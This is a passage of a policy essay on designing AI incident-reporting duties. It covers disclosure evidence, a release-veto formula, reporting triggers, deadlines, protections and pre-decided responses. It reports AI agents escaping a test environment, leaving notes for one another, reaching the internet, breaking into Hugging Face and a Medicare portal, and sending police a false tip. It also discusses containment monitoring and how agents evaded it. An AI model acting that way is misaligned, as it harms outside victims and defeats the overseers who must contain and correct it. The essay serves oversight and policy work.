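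These results conflict less than they seem to. Romanosky and colleagues warned against counting breaches, because a law that forces companies to disclose them will make breaches seem more common even if security improves. Kesari suggests that a national company that improves its security to satisfy the first few states protects its customers everywhere, so later laws may appear to add nothing. Still, the long-run benefit is uncertain, and companies may have had less reason to improve than legislators expected.

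Legislators had assumed that companies would fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this on Home Depot, a home improvement chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They reasoned that customers could leave most easily if a rival Lowe's store was nearby, so they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's with 114 that were farther away. They found no evidence that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales over the 20 weeks around the disclosure.

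The finding is less conclusive than the paper's title. The estimate has a standard error of about 9%, so the economists could have missed a 10% loss of sales. Visits, which they could estimate more precisely, did not fall either. In another study they cite, a retailer's customers spent less through the sales channel that hackers had breached, but many moved to its other channel, and the effect faded with time. Public notice may therefore put only brief pressure on a company whose customers like its products.

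Investors may be a more effective audience. The Dodd-Frank Act requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, a working paper by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), compared these owners' mines with those of other owners and found that citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. The records were already public elsewhere, so the researchers attribute the change to their inclusion in financial reports. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that the study covered 151 registered owners and measured citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections would not explain the fall in citations.

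Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, which summarises the research, says that labour productivity declined alongside the improvement. Inspectors were already visiting these mines and citing violations, so the study tests whether publicity makes the notifier behave better when enforcement is already in place. It can't show what publicity would do without inspectors.

Publicity can also make the notifier behave worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) found that hospitals and surgeons became more selective about whom they treated. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, surgery shifted towards healthier patients, although more of the sicker ones went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them.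 On balance, treatment used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. A developer that must publish its test results could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says that mandated disclosure in general "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Schneider and Ben-Shahar, 2010) mainly blames recipients' inability to use what they are told. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) urges policymakers to decide which problems need a real regulatory response rather than mandate disclosure. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that this criticism ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work. The fall in mine injuries looks like one of them.

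Their critique mainly concerns consumers, who click past fine print they don't have time to read. An office of specialists that receives a few reports a week is much better able to use them, and Kesari's estimate for regulators suggests that informing them helps. The critique applies more to an office that has no specialists or receives far more reports than it can read.

None of these studies tests California's arrangement, in which developers report confidentially to an official who has no power over them. Where public notice reduced harm, it did so by about 5% to 13% overall. A reduction of that size is worthwhile for identity theft or mining injuries, which happen thousands of times a year, but it would leave most of the danger in place for a disaster that might happen once and kill thousands of people.

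### Five reasons a recipient cannot act

A recipient may lack authority, expertise, time, the freedom to speak, or the will to act. Each calls for a different remedy.

| What the recipient lacks | Case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | California's Office of Emergency Services cannot halt a model | A power to issue stop orders, or fast referral to someone who has one |
| Expertise | The EU's AI Office could struggle to repeat a developer's hardest tests | More technical staff and access to outside evaluators |
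| Time | Until 2016, companies could start making a chemical after 90 days unless the EPA had found a risk and acted | A deadline that pauses until the company answers questions, as in merger reviews |
| Freedom to speak | Senator Rockefeller could not consult his staff or a lawyer | Cleared advisers whom the recipient may consult |
| Will | In April 2026, the Senate declined to take up resolutions against arms sales to Israel | A duty to decide by a set date and give reasons |

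A lack of will is the hardest of these to identify. Some senators who voted against taking up the resolutions presumably thought the sales were right, and a recipient that considers the evidence and decides not to intervene has done its job. Requiring recipients to give reasons would help outsiders tell a considered decision from neglect. It could not make a reluctant official act, but a rule that bars release without the official's explicit approval would at least stop the official from allowing it by doing nothing.

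Recipients often lack several of these things at once. If the law had let Rockefeller halt the surveillance programme, he would still have had to judge its legality without an engineer or a lawyer. He might have stopped a useful programme or allowed an illegal one. A veto adds only authority, so its value depends heavily on how well the recipient can judge the information disclosed.

### What a veto would add

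Suppose a law already requires developers to notify an office before each release, and legislators are considering whether to let the office refuse. A simple formula compares the harm a veto would prevent with the cost of its mistakes:

Gain per release = p(1 − s)dL − (1 − p)fC

The following values are illustrative and are not estimates of any real risk. L and C are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

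| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a release is dangerous | 0.02 |
| s | Chance that the developer stops a dangerous release without an order | 0.5 |
| d | Chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous release | 0.6 |
| L | Loss if a dangerous release goes ahead | 1,000 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer wrongly refuses a safe release | 0.2 |
| C | Cost of one wrongful refusal | 20 |

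Two of 100 planned releases are dangerous. The developer stops one of them without being ordered to. The reviewer has a 60% chance of catching the other, which avoids an average loss of 600. The reviewer also wrongly refuses an average of 19.6 of the 98 safe releases, for a total loss of 392. The net gain from the veto is therefore 208 over 100 releases, or 2.08 per release.

If the reviewer catches only 30% of dangerous releases, the saving falls to 300 while the loss from wrongful refusals stays at 392, so the veto causes a net loss of 0.92 per release. With the other values unchanged, a reviewer has to catch at least 39% of dangerous releases to justify the veto.

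| Change from the starting values | Gain per release |
|---|---|
| None | 2.08 |
| Reviewer catches 30% | −0.92 |
| Reviewer catches 30% but wrongly refuses only 10% of safe releases | 1.04 |
| Developers stop 80% of dangerous releases without an order | −1.52 |
| Reviewer catches 30%, but the loss is 10,000 | 26.08 |

When developers stop most dangerous releases on their own, a veto prevents little further harm and still wrongly blocks some releases. Anything that makes notice alone work better, such as publicity that developers fear, therefore weakens the case for adding a veto. A veto is much more valuable when a developer ignores every warning.

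The last row supports the case for a veto. If a release could cause a catastrophe, even a poor reviewer is worth having. But nobody can measure the probability or size of a disaster that has never happened, and an official who assumes a large enough loss can justify almost any refusal. Several of the American proposals for emergency orders would limit this discretion by requiring evidence of a specific danger.

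The formula leaves out several things. A more cautious reviewer will usually catch more dangerous models but also refuse more safe ones, so d and f tend to rise together. Safe models also have to wait for a decision, even if they are approved. On the other hand, a refusal need not be final. The EPA restricts far more new chemicals than it blocks, and an AI reviewer could similarly ask for better safeguards, which would harm a developer less than losing the release.

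Officials would use a stop order only when they had evidence against a particular model, so they would interfere with far fewer safe ones. But they would miss dangers that nobody reported, and might act only after a model had reached its users.

### Would a veto make developers hide what they find?

The calculation assumes that developers test and report as much with a veto as without one. If a bad result could block a release, a company may decide not to look for one, or may describe it vaguely. Reviewers who rely on the company's own tests would then catch fewer dangerous models. In the example, the veto would do more harm than good if the share they catch fell from 60% to below 39%.

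After the Hugging Face breach, Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, said the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities for fear that a report would "automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns" (quoted in Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). No published study appears to have measured whether a veto over AI releases would have this effect, but a company that expects a report to block its release has a clear reason not to file one.

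Laseter's warning applies most strongly to automatic penalties. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where the manufacturer often knows of a defect that customers and regulators cannot see. Parker thinks a good system gives companies reasons to disclose and correct defects, with credible consequences if they fail to act. An official with a veto could do the same by letting the developer propose a repair first and using the veto only if the repair was inadequate. Buie-Moltz notes that the comparison is imperfect because a carmaker can replace a faulty part, while an AI system may behave differently in each new setting.

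Another reply is that a veto can make test results necessary. A developer that needs explicit approval has to show the reviewer evidence of safety, so it gains nothing by refusing to test. Drug companies keep applying to the FDA, even though it can put their trials on hold, because they can't lawfully begin the trials any other way. The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger under stop orders, because a developer that finds nothing can release its model without approval.

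Even under prior approval, a developer might run only the tests it expects its model to pass, much as surgeons took on healthier patients. Outside evaluators would reduce this temptation, because if an independent team is likely to discover that a model is skilled at hacking, the developer has more reason to find out first and prepare an explanation.

Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report. For a voluntary scheme, they also propose that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. These measures address lawsuits and half-hearted cooperation more than the fear that officials will block a release. Legislators could not remove that fear entirely without forbidding officials to act on what they learn, which would defeat the purpose of the veto. They may not offer even milder protection. According to Piper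 Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), Australia promised significant penalties in its announcement but did not mention limits on how officials may use incident reports.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet even when no one can veto their models. A report can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from investors. OpenAI waited at least ten days to tell Australia about an intrusion it had already discovered, although no Australian official could have stopped its models. Removing a veto from a bill would reduce this reluctance but would not make developers candid.

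The objection is hardest to answer for training and internal tests. A developer can be required to justify selling a model before it does so, but it currently needs no permission to train one or to run an agent on its own servers. Some companies would monitor their agents less closely if reporting an escape from a test could lead officials to suspend their research, while failing to look for escapes carried no penalty.

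## How to design the duty

When legislators write a duty to notify, their choices depend on one another. A broad trigger, for instance, does little good if the recipient has too few staff to read the reports, or if companies describe events vaguely because they fear prosecution.

### The trigger

A report can become due when a model causes harm, crosses a limit its operator set, or comes close to doing either, or when a test reveals a dangerous capability. The table applies each trigger to the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July 2026.

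| Trigger | First event that would have required a report | Where the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Perhaps none, if the law requires death, injury or $1 billion in damage | California's law, for three of its four kinds of incident |
| Limit crossed | Agents reach the internet without permission, by 26 May | The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 |
| Near-miss | Agents leave notes for one another on an internal server, by mid-May, if that made a breakout foreseeable | The same guidance |
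| Dangerous capability | The first test to show that the models could break into real networks | Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, still a bill |

Near-misses are the most disputed of the four. In a brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that voluntary channels generally suit near-misses and other early warnings better than mandatory reporting. If a mandatory trigger is too broad, serious reports may be hard to find among the rest. Companies may also stop discussing early warnings with one another if that could create a legal duty to report them. The Forum already runs a sharing scheme for its members and says that information shared in the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements, though the brief gives no examples. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains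 Support* describes a similar proposal, in which reporting would be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near-misses.

GovAI took the opposite view four months later, after the Hugging Face breach. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near-misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Otherwise, it argues, a future incident could reveal an important safety failure without anyone having to report it.

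Evidence from medicine partly supports both sides. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a rule limited to major harm would have missed more than 99% of them. But they also cite an estimate that near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, and reports of them could overwhelm a small office. O'Brien and colleagues point to the recent difficulties of the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual abuse material, as an example of the problems too many reports can cause.

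Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an incident. An agent that takes over a server inside its developer's network has hurt nobody outside, so anyone who defines incidents by harm will call this a near-miss, but October's federal guidance already counts it as an incident. The Forum mainly objects to vague or overly broad triggers, and a short list of specific events would largely address that objection. The list might include an agent reaching the internet without permission, taking administrator-level control of a system outside its task, altering its own logs or copying a model's weights. Companies could report less serious anomalies voluntarily. Voluntary sharing alone seems too weak for the listed events because it depends on somebody at the company realising that an event matters, and OpenAI's leaders had not yet realised this in early July.

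A precise list also leaves companies less room to evade the duty. According to Wei and Heim, US rules were once unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems investigators had raised. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies relied on the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

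Any list of reportable incidents will leave out events that nobody foresaw. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers define incidents for themselves in advance. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. It might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. The developer would support each claim with evidence, and any later event that weakened a claim would count as an incident.

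Ortega applies this to publicly released models but notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too. If OpenAI had been required to argue that its test environment would keep hacking agents contained, the unauthorised connections in May would have weakened the argument and triggered a report. One weakness of the proposal is that the developer writes the claims, and a cautious lawyer would make them few and vague. An agency would therefore have to review each case before relying on it. The word "weakens" also sets no minimum, so a slightly better jailbreak might trigger a report.

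A company should be able to recognise any reporting trigger without a long investigation. California's fourth kind of incident requires both deception of the developer and a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether such conditions hold, so the conditions should not decide whether a report is due. They suggest requiring brief reports for a wide range of events and detailed reports for only a narrow range. They also want regulators to be able to change the range by rule, since some events will become less worth reporting once everyone understands them.

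Because a company could avoid a capability trigger by testing less, a law that requires capability reports should also specify some of the tests.

### The clock

| Rule or proposal | Time allowed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Serious cybersecurity incidents |
| California, emergencies | 24 hours | Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
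| Ortega | 24 hours | Events that weaken a national security case |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Similar incidents, mostly without a requirement of harm |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | Serious incidents, depending on the harm |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Incidents and dangerous capabilities |
| California, other cases | 15 days | Critical safety incidents |

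China's deadlines are the shortest here. Its Cyberspace Administration set them in measures that took effect in November 2025. They apply to operators of affected networks, who can report a break-in without knowing who was behind it. An AI developer may first have to work out whether its own model was responsible, which took OpenAI more than a week in July.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that tight deadlines can lead to premature and unreliable reports if they assume the company has already found the root cause. This is a good argument against requiring a full report within 72 hours, but a weaker one against requiring a brief notice in that time. Wei and Heim suggest an early notice that the company can amend later, as the EU's rules allow. The first notice could be a few lines that an engineer writes in ten minutes, covering what the agent did, which systems it reached, whether it is still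 active and whom to call.

Arnold and Llerena would relax the reporting duty for many incidents, including those like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can focus on containing the damage. They would still let the law require a simple notice at the time and a thorough report afterwards. The notice seems worth requiring whenever an agent reaches an outside system, since some owners will not have detected the intrusion.

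### Where the days went

Hoefer observes that the false tip Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police involves at least three different time intervals. The table lists them separately, both for that incident and for OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal. Two of the Australian figures are ranges because OpenAI discovered the intrusion on an unknown date in August.

| Interval | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police tip |
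|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 44 to 74 days | 72 days |
| Detection to notice | 10 to 40 days | 9 days |
| Notice to somebody able to act | 5 days | At most 1 day |
| Total | 89 days | 81 or 82 days |

The last Australian interval ends when the Australian Signals Directorate learned of the breach. The next table shows how many days each of three reforms would have saved by itself.

| Reform | Days saved in Australia | Days saved in Philadelphia |
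|---|---|---|
| Developer must give notice within 72 hours of detection | 7 to 37 | 6 |
| Recipient passes the notice on the same day | 5 | At most 1 |
| Developer detects the event within a week | 37 to 67 | 65 |

Even with a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI's email would have reached Australia at least 47 days after the intrusion. Faster detection would have saved far more time than the deadline in Philadelphia, and probably in Australia. With all three reforms, somebody able to act would have known within about ten days in both cases. Google has also been slow, taking roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar.

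Legislators could try to shorten the first interval, between an event and the company noticing it, by starting the reporting clock when the company should have noticed instead of when it did. Regulators and companies would then argue over what a competent developer would have noticed. A direct duty to monitor avoids much of that argument, because an inspector can check whether the monitoring exists before anything goes wrong.

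The October guidance, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, gives legislators a starting point. It advises developers to define the boundary of each agent's task and to monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. It also advises them to plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an escaped agent touches them, and to attack their own monitoring tools to find weaknesses. A TechRadar article criticizes the list for omitting the login credentials and access tokens that agents use to act, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

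Monitoring should also cover tasks that look harmless, like those that led to the Medicare intrusion and the police tip. Reviewing every such run in full would be expensive, but a developer could automatically flag any run in which an agent submits a form, uses a credential it was not given or keeps trying after a website blocks it.

Recipients need a staffed channel with a published telephone number, a duty officer and instructions on whom to call at night. Developers need one too, so victims can reach them. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would have helped Hugging Face in July. If each agent carried an identifying mark, a website's owner could call the developer's duty officer within hours, which might shorten the first interval more than any deadline would.

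### One office or several

A company that has to report the same event to several agencies may spend the first day filling in forms. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap. A better model is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the responsible agency.

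O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar clearing house for dangerous capabilities. Developers, outside evaluators and independent researchers would send their evidence to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to groups of "defender" agencies, each with a lead agency for a particular kind of threat. The idea is loosely based on cybersecurity practice, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can fix the flaw before they publish.

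The proposal gives two examples. In one, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and AI companies use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves an openly published biological design tool so that it also helps design pathogens. Nobody can recall the tool, so governments track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures. In both examples, the report helps even though the coordinator cannot stop a release, but the defence against a pathogen takes much longer.

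A clearing house adds a step between the developer and the defenders, and an understaffed one could become another public inbox. Its collected reports would also attract spies. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and agencies to agree on a common way to describe and rank capabilities, so the coordinator can quickly see which reports are urgent. They also recommend that the president or Congress name the lead agencies in advance.

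Victims shouldn't have to wait for any of this. About half of the incidents in TechRadar's count reached an outside party, and those parties need to know which of their systems an agent entered and what it took. The duty to tell them should be separate from the duty to tell the government, so that a company can't meet both by notifying only one.

Some victims will be abroad, as Services Australia was. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to exchange selected information with close allies, and point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. American states may struggle to reciprocate, because some state laws restrict what officials can pass on about companies' internal use of models. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to set up a national reporting system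 before joining its international one. An AI version could begin with a list of national contact points. With such a list, OpenAI would at least have known where to send its email. Developers should also notify foreign victims directly, since the developers' own government may have diplomatic reasons to delay.

### Reporting protection

A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. The National Law Review article advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, because the October guidance does not address which findings they can keep out of court. Wei and Heim warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may also keep fewer records. That risk strengthens GovAI's case for specifying in law which data developers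 must preserve.

The most admired protection for people who report incidents is in NASA's aviation reporting system. NASA removes details that would identify the pilots, mechanics and others who report, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. Since 1975 the system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that other sources missed. Protection seems to appeal to other professions too. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

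Railway officials copied the aviation system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part. Competition makes them reluctant to share technical details, and the labour unions that help run some aviation schemes barely exist in the AI industry. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve. Only a few companies run large swarms of agents, so a detailed report about one swarm would probably reveal which company it came from, even without a name. An aviation-style scheme may therefore suit individual engineers better than companies, if enough of them file reports.

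Few systems are used both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims call for different designs. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems. In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, and companies cooperate partly to get access to its findings. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. Separation also helps because a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad.

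Complete separation would be dangerous, however, because investigators who learned that an agent was still loose on a hospital's network would need to tell somebody with the power to act. The law could let them share what is needed to stop a continuing danger and keep the rest confidential. Companies will ask how officials would define "continuing", and a narrow definition written in advance would reassure them more than a promise of discretion.

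Protection can also go too far. If reporting an event made a company immune, it would immediately report everything, including its own recklessness, to avoid liability. Protecting the contents of prompt reports, but not the conduct they describe, would prevent this. GovAI recommends testing reporting protection in pilots, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection AI developers need to report candidly.

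### Checks on what companies report

Employee reports are the least expensive way to discover that a company has hidden an incident. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that a hacking test could continue, a colleague who disagreed could have told an official. But fear of exposure stops many people from reporting, even when they are promised anonymity, and investigators struggle to follow up a report if they cannot question its author. Employees also cannot report a problem that nobody at the company has noticed.

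Auditors can examine records that no employee has thought to question. But they usually visit only periodically, so they are better at judging whether a company's monitoring works than at warning a victim. An audit could include a drill, in which the auditor secretly has an agent cross a boundary and measures how long the company takes to detect it, tell its leaders and draft a notice. This would test the first two intervals before a real victim depended on them.

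Evaluators who work inside the company could see incidents as they happen, whereas METR and Redwood Research came to OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator with continuous access to the logs could have read the alarm of 27 June that day and asked why the test was still running. The arrangement would need some conditions:

- The evaluator can see internal tests and unreleased models, including work that the company does not plan to publish.
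- The evaluator reports certain events directly to the government office, without the company's permission.
- The company cannot choose, dismiss or pay the evaluator. A levy on all frontier developers could cover the cost.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers may come to share their view of what is normal. Wei and Heim similarly note that close cooperation between regulator and industry helped reporting in aviation, but would raise fears of regulatory capture if governments copied it for AI. Moving evaluators to a different company every year or two would reduce the risk, though it would sacrifice some expertise. Companies will worry about their secrets, especially if an evaluator might later work for a rival.

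### A response decided in advance

The Frontier Model Forum argues, and critics of the industry would accept, that requiring reports does not create the capacity to respond to them. It recommends that institutions build that capacity at the same time as the duty, with designated staff and clear procedures. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, likewise argue for comprehensive emergency protocols for when people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system.

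The main reason to decide early is that there may be little time to respond. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at the federal workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. An official who first has to work out which agency is responsible, and whether it has legal authority, will almost certainly be too late. The table suggests a response for each kind of report.

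| Report | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability before release | The clearing house alerts defenders, and release waits while they make repairs | An official with the necessary power extends the wait or blocks release |
| Agents cross a limit during a test | The developer pauses that test and similar ones until an evaluator has checked the containment | An official issues a stop order |
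| Agents enter an outside system | The developer stops them, tells the victim and hands over its logs | An official orders a halt and warns other possible victims |
| Near-miss not on the mandatory list | Investigators record it and look for patterns | No enforcement, unless the danger is continuing |

After the emergency, Ortega would also have the agency investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model, and let it require all relevant developers to improve their security, including those that had no incident. This would spread lessons through the industry faster than voluntary exchange. But rivals would also bear costs because of one company's accident, so the agency should have to publish its reasons.

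The second row of the table can be traced through what happened at OpenAI in July. Suppose that a law had already required the pause, a notice within 24 hours and an independent check before any restart:

1. On 5 July, responders find that agents in a hacking test have taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI pauses the test and all similar ones.
2. By 6 July, OpenAI sends a brief notice to the duty officer. It describes what the agents did and leaves the cause for a later report.
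3. On 7 July, when OpenAI in fact restarted its hacking tests, it may not yet do so. It must first repair the server and replay the agents' actions against the new controls.
4. An evaluator whom OpenAI did not choose then looks for other ways out. If agents can still reach the internet, the pause continues, and the duty officer warns other developers that run similar tests.
5. If OpenAI restarts without the evaluator's approval, the official issues a stop order with daily fines. A court can review the order afterwards.

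In reality, agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face three days later. The pause would have prevented that attack if it had still been in force on 11 July or if the evaluator had found the agents' way out, but neither is certain. Arnold and Llerena say the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and a replay would have tested only the route OpenAI already knew about. A good evaluator might have missed the flaw too.

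The procedure would have required OpenAI to pause research it considered urgent, and some pauses will follow events that turn out to be harmless. Because the evaluator's approval ends the pause, an overworked government office could not prolong it by failing to reply. But the power to approve gives the evaluator much of the power of a regulator, so the law should specify how OpenAI could appeal a refusal and how an official could overrule a careless approval.
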